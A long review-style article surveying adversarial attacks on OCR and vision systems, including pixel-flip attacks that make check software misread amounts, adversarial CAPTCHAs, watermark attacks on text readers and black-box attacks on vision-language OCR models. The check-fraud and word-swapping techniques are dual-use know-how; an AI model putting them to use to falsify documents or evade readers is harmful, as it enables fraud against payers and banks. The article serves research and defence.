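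People made more mistakes with this noise than with the same noise turned upside down, so the loss of image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. In a second test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an airplane with noise designed to make a network classify it as a dog. They chose the class targeted by the noise more than half the time. With unlimited time, however, they generally still saw the original class.

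Later work, which set no time limit, found a much smaller effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two almost identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed a cat. At a change of 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the attack hadn't been built against picked that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

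These experiments suggest that small perturbation budgets don't change how people label images. A slight preference in a forced comparison is a much weaker effect than misreading a 3 as a 5. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is larger, at about 77 of 255 intensity steps. Neither study tested symbols, and Elsayed and colleagues observed that their noise often worked by altering texture and disrupting edges. Digits have edges but almost no texture, so the size of the effect could differ.

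Elsayed and colleagues also note that fooling people who have unlimited time requires a better standard of truth than human labels. For written symbols, that standard can sometimes be what the writer meant. If someone alters a check for 100 so that every clerk reads 700, the payer still meant 100, and software that kept reading 100 would protect the payer despite disagreeing with every clerk. Human agreement is the right standard for what an image shows, but a bank may care more about what the customer originally wrote.

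### Digits without an agreed label

Sometimes researchers can compare models with people without deciding the true label in advance. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until two models disagreed. To make model A see a 3 and model B a 7, they raised the score

$$c = \min\{p_A(3),\; 1-p_A(7),\; p_B(7),\; 1-p_B(3)\},$$

where $p_A(3)$ is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 3. If A gives 0.9 for "3" and 0.05 for "7", while B gives 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. Whatever the image shows, at least one of the models must be wrong about it.

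Thirty people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. They gave each of the ten digits its own probability, so they could report two digits or none. Most images on which two ordinary classifiers confidently disagreed looked meaningless to people. Analysis by synthesis, which uses a separate generative model for each digit, predicted people's ratings best, but no model predicted them fully. Analysis by synthesis also recognised only 14% to 18% of the new digits that Tramèr and colleagues made under ℓ∞ budgets. A model can therefore predict people's ratings of strange images well and still misclassify a digit after a small change that matters to people.

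People also disagree with each other. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits near a network's boundary between two classes, using a diffusion model to keep them looking like handwriting. After excluding the 154 of 400 participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 readings of 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five readings were one of the two intended digits. Participants gave differing answers for more than half of the images.

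With about six readings per image, a single slip counts as disagreement. But some of the disagreement reflected consistent differences between people. Adjusting a network to one participant's answers improved its predictions of that person's later choices for 241 of the 246 people, by about five percentage points on average. For such images, whether a 70% rule is met depends partly on who was in the sample. A dataset could instead record the share of readers who chose each digit.

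### CAPTCHAs that use adversarial noise

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from automated programs, often by asking the user to type distorted characters. Here the website's operator is the attacker and the program that reads the characters is the target, so the operator wants noise that stops programs without bothering people.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *A blessing in disguise*, first asked 77 people to read single characters under increasing noise. Random noise lowered people's accuracy and hardly affected an OCR program, while adversarial noise had the opposite effect. Converting the images to black and white removed most of the adversarial noise, however, and the program recovered. An attack can't easily use gradients to get around this step, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore replaced it in the gradient calculation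 with a steep but smooth curve,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-0.8)/0.05}},$$

which rises from 0.12 at a pixel value of 0.7 to 0.88 at 0.9. The table shows how well the program and 164 people then read four-character CAPTCHAs.

| Difficulty | Program, no added noise | Program, adversarial noise | People, no added noise | People, adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 99% | 94% |
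| Medium | 91% | 0% | 73% | 65% |
| Hard | 81% | 4% | 56% | 49% |

The added noise lowered people's accuracy by five to eight percentage points at every level of distortion, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it adds no burden for people. Without the noise, the program beat people at all three levels, and its lead grew as the distortion increased, which shows that ordinary text CAPTCHAs were already failing in 2019.

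Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, also used confusable characters. They drew each character by mixing about 90% of its own pixels with 40% of a wrong character's, placed it on a picture, and added adversarial noise. People read 400 four-character images with 91.25% accuracy and took 8.5 seconds per image. Earlier work reported 89.8% and 7.5 seconds for ordinary CAPTCHAs, but with different images and readers. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, recognized 99% of single characters without these changes and 2% with them.

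The claim that programs solve fewer than one in a million of these CAPTCHAs is too strong. The published four-character rates match the single-character rates raised to the fourth power, a calculation that assumes errors are independent. Even on that assumption, the AlexNet network would solve about 24 in a million. After adversarial training, it read 17.7% of single characters, which works out to roughly one four-character CAPTCHA in 1,000. That is enough for a program that can try thousands of times. All the programs in both studies date from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show that this noise would stop current image-reading AI models.

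The human result depended on first removing easily confused characters. Shao and colleagues left out the digit 0 and both cases of C, O and S. Among the remaining characters, people were least accurate on "1" (81.25%), and in two thirds of those errors they read it as "i". The researchers suggest leaving out easily confused characters in real use too. Without "1" and "i", the remaining 53 characters would still allow almost eight million different four-character CAPTCHAs.

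## Attacks on black-and-white text, from single digits to bank checks

Software that reads checks, licence plates and invoices usually converts each image to pure black and white first, a step that removed most of the adversarial noise from CAPTCHAs. Balkanski and colleagues tested whether they could still attack systems that work on black-and-white images. Their targets were increasingly complex: single handwritten characters, handwritten numbers, printed words and the check software that US banks use for mobile deposits. The attack worked on all of them, though much less often on the checks.

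### Which changes survive the conversion

Balkanski and colleagues binarised images by setting pixel values from 0 to 127 to 0 and values from 128 to 255 to 1. This removes most faint noise, which rarely moves a pixel across the threshold. It would also undo most of the changes in *Adversarial Ink* (2023), an attack that slightly varies the darkness of the ink and leaves the background unchanged.

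Rounding pixels to black or white helps much less against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. When Schott and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary digit network, the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 0.08 to 0.34, but the median number of changed pixels rose only from 9 to 11. A fully black or white pixel has to change by 0.5 to cross the threshold, so the attacks that succeeded at 0.34 must have used the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. If the image is already black and white when the attacker gets it, the attacker can only flip pixels from one to the other.

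Gradient attacks don't suit this setting. Their small steps disappear in the rounding, and a step large enough to flip one pixel usually flips many others too. The attacker instead has to decide which pixels to flip:

$$\min_{x' \in \{0,1\}^d,\ \|x - x'\|_0 \le k} F_y(x')$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, $k$ is the largest number of flips allowed, and $F_y(x')$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $y$. There are about 35 quadrillion ways to choose 7 pixels out of 784, so trying them all is impractical.

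### How SCAR chooses pixels

The simplest version of the attack is a greedy search. It tries flipping each pixel in turn, keeps the flip that most lowers confidence in the correct label, and repeats from the new image. It stops when the label changes or the budget runs out.

The three-pixel classifier from the first section illustrates one round of this search. It classifies a perfect L, (1, 1, 1), as L with 73% confidence. Erasing either stem pixel raises the confidence to 95%, while erasing the foot lowers it to 2%, so the search erases the foot. Erasing a pixel at random would have raised the confidence two times out of three.

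The greedy search often leaves isolated specks, which are easy to see on a black-and-white page. It also needs a separate query for every pixel it tries, which means 784 queries per flip on an MNIST digit, and commercial software may charge for each query.

SCAR, short for Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems, addresses both. It normally tests only pixels on the border between black and white, so its changes look like slightly rough stroke edges. To save queries, it first tries the eight neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and any pixels that looked promising in the previous round. If one of these lowers the confidence by at least 10 percentage points, SCAR flips the best one without testing the rest. Otherwise it tests the whole border. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, and a pixel that matters in one round usually matters in the next.

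SCAR typically flips slightly more pixels than the simple search. Neither is certain to find the smallest set of flips, because two flips that do little separately may change the answer together. The numbers below are therefore upper limits on how many flips an attacker needs.

### Single digits and letters

Balkanski and colleagues trained five types of model on black-and-white versions of MNIST and EMNIST. From EMNIST they kept only the lower-case letters, since reading "C" as "c" doesn't change a word. They attacked ten correctly read images per class, for a total of 100 digits and 260 letters. Each attack could flip a number of pixels equal to a fifth of the character's ink pixels, so a digit drawn with 100 pixels allowed 20 flips.

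They compared SCAR and the simple search with two existing attacks. SimBA picks pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers the confidence at all. Pointwise adds random specks until the model makes a mistake, then removes as many as it can without restoring the right answer. The table gives approximate success rates for one network on digits and another on letters.

| Attack | Digits | Letters |
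|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy search | near 100% | near 100% |
| SCAR | near 100% | near 100% |
| Pointwise | 85% | 98% |
| SimBA | 40% | 65% |

The simple search made the network misread 80% of the digits by flipping at most 7 pixels in each, under 1% of the image. SimBA did badly because it used up its budget on flips that had little effect.

The full budget is large enough that some changes within it could give a digit a new true label, since Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. This is less likely with 7 flips, but Balkanski and colleagues call the changes to the checks unnoticeable without reporting a test with human readers.

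### Handwritten numbers and printed words

The next target was an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step. It read whole numbers of two to eight digits, cut from real checks of a Uruguayan bank. It read 85.7% of the test numbers correctly, which would have won a 2014 competition on the same images. SCAR and the simple search again needed the fewest flips, while SimBA succeeded less than 20% of the time. An attacker needs to change only one digit to change the number, but SimBA scattered its flips over several digits in these images of about 50,000 pixels and didn't change any digit enough to cause a misreading.

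For printed text, Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program. They printed four-letter English words in 15-point Arial and chose 100 that Tesseract read correctly. An attack succeeded only if Tesseract then read a different dictionary word, so reading "one" as "oe", for example, counted as a failure.

Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words. This is surprising because print is more regular than handwriting, but the letters were small. At that size, a stroke is probably only a pixel or two wide, so one pixel can join two strokes or break one. The same flip would be a much smaller change on a high-resolution scan.

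The published word list shows that SCAR changed the program's reading of 76 of the 100 words. In 34 of them the program replaced one letter, as in "hail" to "fail", "cape" to "tape" and "boll" to "boil". In 16 it dropped a letter ("warp" to "war"), and in 7 it added one ("twin" to "twins"). Many of the replacements are similar letters, such as h and n or t and f. But "yarn" became "yam" because the program read "rn" as "m", an error that a confusion matrix of single letters can't record.

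Requiring a real word makes the attack harder. SCAR failed on 24 words, including "okay", "waxy" and "yeah", which have few similar words. Balkanski and colleagues suggest this is why SCAR reached nearly 100% success on digits but not on words, since any string of digits is a possible number. Pointwise did best on Tesseract, perhaps because it starts from a heavily altered image and can reach a less similar word.

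The same requirement makes the successful attacks harder to notice, because a spelling checker accepts both "fail" and "hail". The study's dictionary also accepted "tel" for "tell" and "ed" for "aged", so a stricter word list would have given a lower success rate.

### Why the second amount on a check helps

The check software was the hardest target. It uses two models, and the amount read in figures must match the amount read in words. If an attacker alters the two fields separately, the software might read a check for 100 as 700 in figures and "five hundred" in words, and would then flag the check.

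Confusable pairs also help the attacker less here, because the attack must produce the same wrong amount in both fields, and digits that look alike rarely have names that look alike. A 1 resembles a 7, but "one" doesn't resemble "seven". Some number words look alike when their numerals don't: "fifteen" looks like "fifty", but 15 and 50 differ in both digits.

Finding a wrong amount that both models rate as likely is difficult because each model reports confidence only for its few most likely amounts. On an unaltered check, the two lists may share only the correct amount. Balkanski and colleagues therefore first altered both fields to lower the models' confidence in the correct amount, without targeting any particular wrong one. They then looked for a wrong amount that appeared on both lists and ran a targeted version of SCAR on each field.

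The software read the same wrong amount in both fields on 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1%. For example, it read a check for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in each field. On other checks, it read $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3.

Balkanski and colleagues call a result high-confidence if both models assign the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. They report this for 76.5% of the successful attacks, which isn't a whole number of checks out of 19 but would fit 13 out of 17. In these cases, the attack flipped an average of 11.77 pixels in the figures and 14.85 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. It averaged 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words, so the words took more than five times as many queries but only about a quarter more flips.

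The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% on single digits to 17.1% on checks, which suggests that the second field protects against the attack. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to the second field, because the check software also used different models, larger images and shortened lists of answers. Estimating its effect would require knowing how often the attack could fool each field alone. If it almost always could, the need for the two fields to agree would account for most of the difference.

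This redundancy also protects less against attacks than against accidental errors. If two independent models each misread 1% of checks by accident, both would be wrong on about 1 check in 10,000, and even then they would usually disagree about the amount. An attacker can target the same wrong amount in both fields, so multiplying the two error rates greatly underestimates the risk.

### Two theorems about robust classifiers

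Alongside these attacks, Balkanski and colleagues proved that some classifiers of black-and-white images can withstand many pixel flips. In the first theorem, there are $m$ classes and $d$ pixels. It states that a classifier exists for which every class contains at least one image whose label survives

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \log m}}{2}$$

flips. With 784 pixels and 10 classes, that is about 166, more than a fifth of the image.

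The proof gives each of the ten classes a template in which every pixel is black or white at random. The classifier assigns an image to the class whose template matches it in the most pixels. Two random templates differ in about 392 of 784 pixels, and the chance that a given pair differs in fewer than 332 is at most 1%. Ten templates form 45 pairs, so the chance that any pair is that close is at most 45%. Some set of ten templates must therefore have every pair at least 332 pixels apart. An image identical to one of these templates keeps its label until an attacker has flipped about half that distance, or 166 pixels.

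These templates look like television static, and the theorem guarantees this robustness for only one image per class. Images of handwritten digits are mostly blank and lie much closer together. If flipping 20 pixels turns a 3 into a valid 5, then by the half-distance argument from the theory section, no classifier can read both digits correctly against an attacker who can flip 10.

The second theorem covers typical images instead of the best one, but only for two classes. It states that a classifier exists for which a random image needs at least $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips on average before its label changes, which is 3.5 flips for 784 pixels. The classifier gives one label to images with more than half of their pixels set to 1 and the other label to the rest, with a special rule for ties. A random image has about 392 such pixels, give or take 14, so it usually takes several flips to cross the halfway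 point. The bound is loose, since the true average for this classifier is about 11.

"Random" here means that each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. Real digits cover much less than half of the image with ink, so this classifier would give all of them the same label. An attacker would need to flip hundreds of pixels to change that label, but only because the classifier can't tell a 3 from a 5. This is the excessive invariance described in the theory section.

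The theorems show that no attack can guarantee success against every possible classifier by flipping a few pixels, but not that a useful classifier can be this robust.

### Guarantees for real digits

Guarantees for trained networks are much smaller, but they apply to real handwriting. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) applied randomised smoothing to black-and-white MNIST digits. The method has a network classify many copies of a digit, each with some pixels flipped at random, and takes the most common answer. A few deliberate flips can shift the vote only by a limited amount, so a clear majority proves that they cannot change the answer.

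The proof covered 92.1% of test digits against one flip, 53.9% against three and 9.7% against seven. The average guarantee was about 3.5 flips, which matches the figure from the second theorem only by coincidence. An exhaustive search showed that the network was safe on 95.4% of digits against any single flip and on 92.6% against any two, while the proof covered only 77.4% against two. Such proofs can therefore understate robustness considerably.

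Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid pixels instead of flipping them. Their classifier takes a majority vote over many copies of a digit, each keeping only 45 of the 784 pixels, chosen at random. If an attacker changes 8 pixels, a copy has a 62% chance of containing none of them, so the attack can change at most 38% of the votes. A digit that started with more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps its majority. This proved over half of the test digits safe against any change to 8 pixels, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 97%.

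*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) raised the median guarantee to 12 pixels by dividing the pixels among many small models, so that each changed pixel affects only one model's vote. If 40 models vote for "4" and 16 for "9", an attacker has to change more than 12 votes to make "9" win.

Both studies used greyscale digits, so they are only roughly comparable with the attack on black-and-white images. But the simple search fooled an undefended network on 80% of digits with 7 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi could guarantee correct classification of more than half of digits with any 8 pixels changed. Much of the weakness to pixel flips therefore comes from ordinary training rather than from the digits themselves. These proofs cover only single digits, not whole checks.

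### Limits of the check test and later work

Balkanski and colleagues altered image files, so their result doesn't show whether such small changes would survive printing and photographing. They tested only whether the software misread the amount, not whether a bank would accept the deposit. *Check Image Analysis*, a Federal Reserve guide to check fraud, describes steps that follow reading, including comparison with databases and a search for signs of alteration. Balkanski and colleagues also cite more than $1.3 billion in check fraud losses in 2018, but that total covers every kind of check fraud.

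SCAR also needs the model's confidence scores, which the licensed software reported. Hiding these scores would stop SCAR in its published form, but Pointwise needs only the label and fooled the digit network about 85% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) describes an attack on newer text-recognition systems that uses only the text they return, although it makes graded changes instead of flipping pixels.

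No later study seems to have repeated the attack on commercial check software. In *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, Bayram and Barner (2022) proposed another attack on black-and-white images, but tested it on three classification networks. Comparing the two amounts on a check is still a standard idea. *Check Field Detection Agent using Multimodal Large Language and Vision Language Models* (2025) lists it among the uses of extracted check fields.

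*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test, though it involved no deliberate attack. It tested a range of systems, including general-purpose AI models from 2025, on 750 synthetic checks. Each field was scored with F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values found. A perfect reader scores 1. For the amount in figures, the commercial AI systems scored between 0.874 and 0.994. Some mid-sized open models misspelled payees' names by confusing similar letters, such as g and y or e and i.

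Their instructions asked for the amount only as a number. GPT-5 was the only model that also returned the amount in words, with an F1 of 0.957. A bank that used the other systems this way would have no second reading to compare. It could compare GPT-5's two readings, but both come from one model that sees the whole check, so an error in one field might influence its reading of the other.

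## Attacks on systems that read whole lines and pages

A program that reads a whole line or page can return a string of any length, so an attacker can make it drop or insert characters as well as mistake one for another. The surrounding words also affect how it reads an unclear letter, which sometimes corrects an error and sometimes causes one.

### From an image to a string

Older text readers cut a line into characters and classify each one, so a cut in the wrong place causes errors. Newer ones, including recent versions of Tesseract, process the whole line. The network divides it into narrow vertical slices and gives each slice a probability for every character and for a "blank", meaning no new character. The training data contains the text of each line but not the position of each character. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore adds up the probabilities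 of every alignment that produces the same string:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A(t)} \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(a_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ the string and $M$ the number of slices. $A(t)$ contains the alignments that become $t$ after merging repeated characters and then removing blanks. Suppose an "l" covers two slices, and the network gives each slice a 60% chance of "l" and a 40% chance of blank. Three alignments produce a single "l", with a total probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 84%. If an attack lowers "l" to 20% in both slices and raises blank to 80%, the total drops to 36% and the most likely output is no letter, so an attacker can delete a letter without making it look like another one.

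The usual measure of damage is the character error rate,

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from the correct text, and $N$ is the length of the correct text. The rate can exceed 1 if the output contains a lot of extra text. It says little about meaning. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, made a program read "A robot may not injure a human being" with "now" in place of "not". That is one wrong character in 36, a rate of 2.8%. A page of gibberish has a far higher rate, but anyone who looks at it will notice.

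### Swapping words for their opposites

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, chose meaning as their measure. They had full access to Tesseract and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'), t') + \|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

The first term is small when the network gives the attacker's string $t'$ a high probability, the second penalises large changes to the image, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change. It was tested on 120 pairs of English opposites with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", printed in 16 font styles. Tesseract returned the opposite word for at least 90% of the words in 14 of the styles, and for 79% in the most resistant style, regular Courier.

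The list has only 120 word pairs, but 2,207 of the 7,945 Hillary Clinton emails searched contain a word from it. In one of these emails, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, so the United States appeared to be withdrawing troops from Afghanistan while its allies sent more.

Other programs often process the recognized text before anyone reads it, in which case the altered text doesn't have to make sense. Song and Shmatikov attacked 250 film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled as positive or negative. In one, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk". The classifier's accuracy on Tesseract's output fell from 100% to 5%.

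The attack was fragile in other ways. A change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because the network's reading of "in" depends on the letters around it. The altered images also failed on other programs. One of these, OCRopus, rounds pixels to black and white, which removes nearly all the noise. Song and Shmatikov got one printed and scanned image of "superiority" read as "inferiority", but it needed a change about five times as large as those in their digital examples, and Tesseract usually rejects images that noisy.

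### Hiding the changes in a watermark

Grey noise is easy to see on a white page, so *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) confined it to a watermark across the text, which readers are used to ignoring. The attack had full access to Calamari, an open-source text reader, and one version could change pixels inside the watermark by up to 0.2. Calamari returned the attacker's text every time, in all five fonts, even when the target was an unrelated word of the same length. The table gives the mean squared pixel change for words in Arial, on a scale of 0 to 255 per pixel.

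| Change to the word | White background | Inside a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with a similar one | 29.8 | 9.4 |
| Replace a letter with a random one | 36.7 | 11.1 |
| Replace a letter with a dissimilar one | 42.5 | 12.7 |
| Insert a letter | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| Delete a letter | 19.2 | 4.4 |

Two letters are "similar" here if the network's logits for them are close. Reaching a dissimilar letter took 35% to 43% more change than reaching a similar one, but the attack still succeeded. For an attacker with full access, then, confusability reduces the change needed to cause an error but does not limit which errors are possible. Deletion needed the least change, as the two-slice example would suggest.

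The distortion figures for the watermark can't include the watermark itself. It darkens white paper by about 81 of 255 levels, so covering just 1% of the image would already give a mean squared change of 66. Before any attack, the plain watermark reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four fonts, and to 7% in Courier, which has thin strokes. The plain watermark may therefore be enough for an attacker who wants to cause any error rather than a specific one. When Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the watermark to favour the correct text, accuracy returned to 100%.

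Placing the watermark about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter reduced success to between 36% and 45% in the four thicker fonts, and the attack needed far larger changes. The network uses neighbouring pixels to read a letter, but the letter's own pixels have more influence on the result.

A preliminary study on Chinese text, *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020), reports that some of its images also fooled Tesseract, a program the attack had not used. Targeted attacks on text can therefore transfer between programs at least occasionally, although Song and Shmatikov's did not.

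### Handwriting and word pieces

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR, which transcribes a line one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the image and the tokens it has already produced. They had full access to the model's smallest version and attacked it on 1,861 lines handwritten by 128 people. They limited the ℓ2 size of each change to about 1% of the ℓ2 size of the image. Untargeted attacks within this limit raised the character error rate above 1, and the researchers could not see the changes in their examples.

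Targeted attacks, which had to replace one randomly chosen token with the model's tenth choice and leave the rest of the line intact, succeeded less often. The best method, an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, succeeded on 25.7% of lines, and two others on about 8.5%. These rates are far below those on Tesseract, but the tests were very different. Song and Shmatikov picked words with similar spellings and ran 1,000 steps per image, while Beerens and Higham ran at most 50. The tenth choice is also a fairly distant target. In Beerens and Higham's untargeted tests, the easiest token to reach was almost always the model's second choice.

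### An attack that sees only the text

These attacks all require access to the model's internals, but a customer of an online service normally sees only the output text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* describes an attack for this case on DeepSeek-OCR (also called Deep-OCR), which compresses a page into a few hundred visual tokens and uses a language model to write out the text.

With no probabilities to work from, the attack compares strings. The similarity of two strings $a$ and $b$ is

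$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|},$$

where $M$ is now the number of characters in matching blocks and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. "Pay 100" and "Pay 700" match in six of seven characters, so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.86. An untargeted attack tries to lower the similarity between the new output and the original one. A targeted attack tries to raise the similarity to a string of the attacker's choice.

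To find out which way to change the image, the attack adds a random noise pattern $u$, reads the page, subtracts the same pattern from the starting image and reads it again. If adding the pattern damages the text more than subtracting it, the attack moves the image towards the pattern. Averaging over $q$ patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x' + h u_i) - L(x' - h u_i)}{2h}\, u_i$$

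Here $L$ is the quantity to reduce and $h$ sets the strength of the noise. The attack then steps against $\hat{g}$ and clips every pixel to within 8/255 of the original. With four patterns per step and 20 steps, it makes at most 181 queries per page, however many pixels the page has. The attack's weakness is that a pattern provides no information if both noisy versions produce identical text. Rounding and JPEG compression before the reading make this more likely.

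The attacks have not succeeded so far. The researchers counted an untargeted attack as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less, and none of the nine English pages in their pilot met that threshold. Their targeted attacks on Chinese pages didn't change the output at all. A targeted attack counted as successful only if the loss fell to 5% of its starting value, which is a very strict rule. If the target differs from the original in one character out of 1,000, the loss starts at 0.001, so a single wrong character anywhere on the page means failure.

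The severe failures come from demonstration pages that the researchers kept out of the pilot. On one page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself and leaked parts of its instructions and layout markers. The similarity was 0.057, which would also have missed the threshold. On another page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters and did not contain the requested phrase.

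It isn't clear that the attack caused these failures, because the comparisons with random noise, blur and repeated readings of the clean page were still unfinished. DeepSeek-OCR can also get stuck repeating itself without any attack, as Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) observed in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* on ordinary rendered pages with about 3,500 tokens of text. So far, the study demonstrates a way to search using text alone and some pages on which the model fails, but not a working attack.

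### When language context repairs and when it rewrites

A good reader combines the shape of a word with how likely the word is in the sentence. Suppose an attack alters an image of "hail" so that its shape favors "fail" by 3 to 1, but the sentence is about a storm and favors "hail" by 50 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 3 for "hail", or about 94%, so the reader still chooses the right word. In a sentence about troop numbers, "increase" and "decrease" may be equally likely, so the choice depends on the image. Context therefore protects well against accidental confusions, which often produce nonsense, but less well against an attacker who can look for a wrong word that fits.

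The same weighing causes errors when the true text is improbable. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 systems, including vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page and printed the result clearly, so a correct reading had to keep the odd spellings. In one version, they replaced letters with similar-looking ones, turning "standard" into "stsndord". The table gives the share of English words that five systems misread or left out.

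| System | Unaltered pages | Altered words | Other words on the altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35% | 0.78% | 0.52% |
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 1.57% | 1.09% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 4.30% | 2.91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 3.24% | 2.27% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34% | 10.63% | 7.56% |

Errors spread to unaltered words, on which Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose sevenfold. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems mainly to how strongly each relies on language. Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it is a general-purpose model but still did better than Tesseract.

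On pages with scrambled letters, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the original spelling in 31% of its errors, or roughly 1% of the altered words. Lee and colleagues report the 31% as a share of altered words, but it must be a share of errors because the categories in their breakdown add up to 100% without including correct readings. In a separate test, they highlighted one word per page and asked the model to read it. It restored the original spelling of 6.0% of the words with look-alike letters, and of none in which random letters replaced the whole word. With scrambled letters, it restored up to 10% of short words but none with eight letters or more. The model seems to correct an altered word only when the word still resembles a real one.

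Liang and colleagues tested systems on pages of random letters, where knowledge of language can't help. At its highest compression, DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% on normal text to 20% on random letters. With more visual tokens per page, it fell from 98% to 62%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 99% to 57%. Random letters in mixed case are harder for any system to read, because "c" and "C" differ only in size, but PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, fell only from 94% to 90%. Most of the loss in the other systems therefore probably comes from their reliance on language.

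Context also can't help with text that a model doesn't detect. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 383 real images with text that people can read but models often miss, such as mirrored words or letters made of dots. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 26.5% of the questions about these images, Kimi-K3 35.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 45.2%. Training a small model to read such text without first rotating or resizing the image raised its score from 29.8% to 57.1%, but it got slightly worse on stylised letters.

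These images are deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate everyday error rates. *VACoT* (2025), a similar test, even excludes the images that both GPT-5 and another model could read.

### Amounts, codes and licence plates

Context is less help with an amount of money. If an attack makes a 1 look three times as much like a 7 as like a 1, and the context favours neither 100 nor 700, the reader will choose 700 with 75% confidence. The same holds for serial numbers, passwords and number plates, where almost any string is possible. A fixed format can help a little by ruling out the letter O where a plate must have a digit, but it doesn't rule out a 7 in place of a 1.

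A stronger language model may even do harm. *LinguDistill* (2026) strengthened the language ability of a small vision-language model, and the model's errors on a test of non-words rose from 4 in 50 to 11 in 50. It read "PEAEC" as "peace" and shortened 5.04 to 5. The spelling correction might seem helpful, but shortening a number on an invoice would produce a wrong amount.

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar divide under ordinary damage such as blur and distortion. Across 18 systems, accuracy under the worst damage averaged 83% of its original level for documents, signs and similar text, but 68% for charts, diagrams and tables. Missing context may be part of the reason, though questions about the second group also require the model to match numbers with the right rows and labels.

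Numbers are protected when a second piece of information has to agree with them, like the amount in words on a check. When Song and Shmatikov changed "May 19" to "May 21" in an email, they also had to change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" to avoid an obvious contradiction. In the same email, Tesseract read "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and "Terry" as "Jerry", and nothing nearby contradicted either error.

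A licence plate shows its number only once, but a system could check its reading by comparing the car's make and colour with the registration record. Shrestha and colleagues tested their marks only on cropped image files of plate characters. On the road, such marks would have to work at many distances and angles and in changing light.

The law has so far concentrated on simpler methods. Florida's red-light cameras and toll booths identify drivers by their plates (Jacksonville Today, *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida*, 2025). On 1 October 2025, Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) changed altering or obscuring a plate from a noncriminal traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour. The maximum penalty is a $500 fine and 60 days in jail (WIOD, *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates*, 2025).

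The act also bans devices that swap, flip or cover plates. The Space Coast Rocket reports that owning one is a second-degree misdemeanour, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to commit or flee a crime is a felony. After drivers complained that ordinary frames might now be illegal, the state explained in a memo that a frame may cover the lettering at the bottom of the plate. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law*, the main targets are tinted covers and devices that hide plates from police and cameras.

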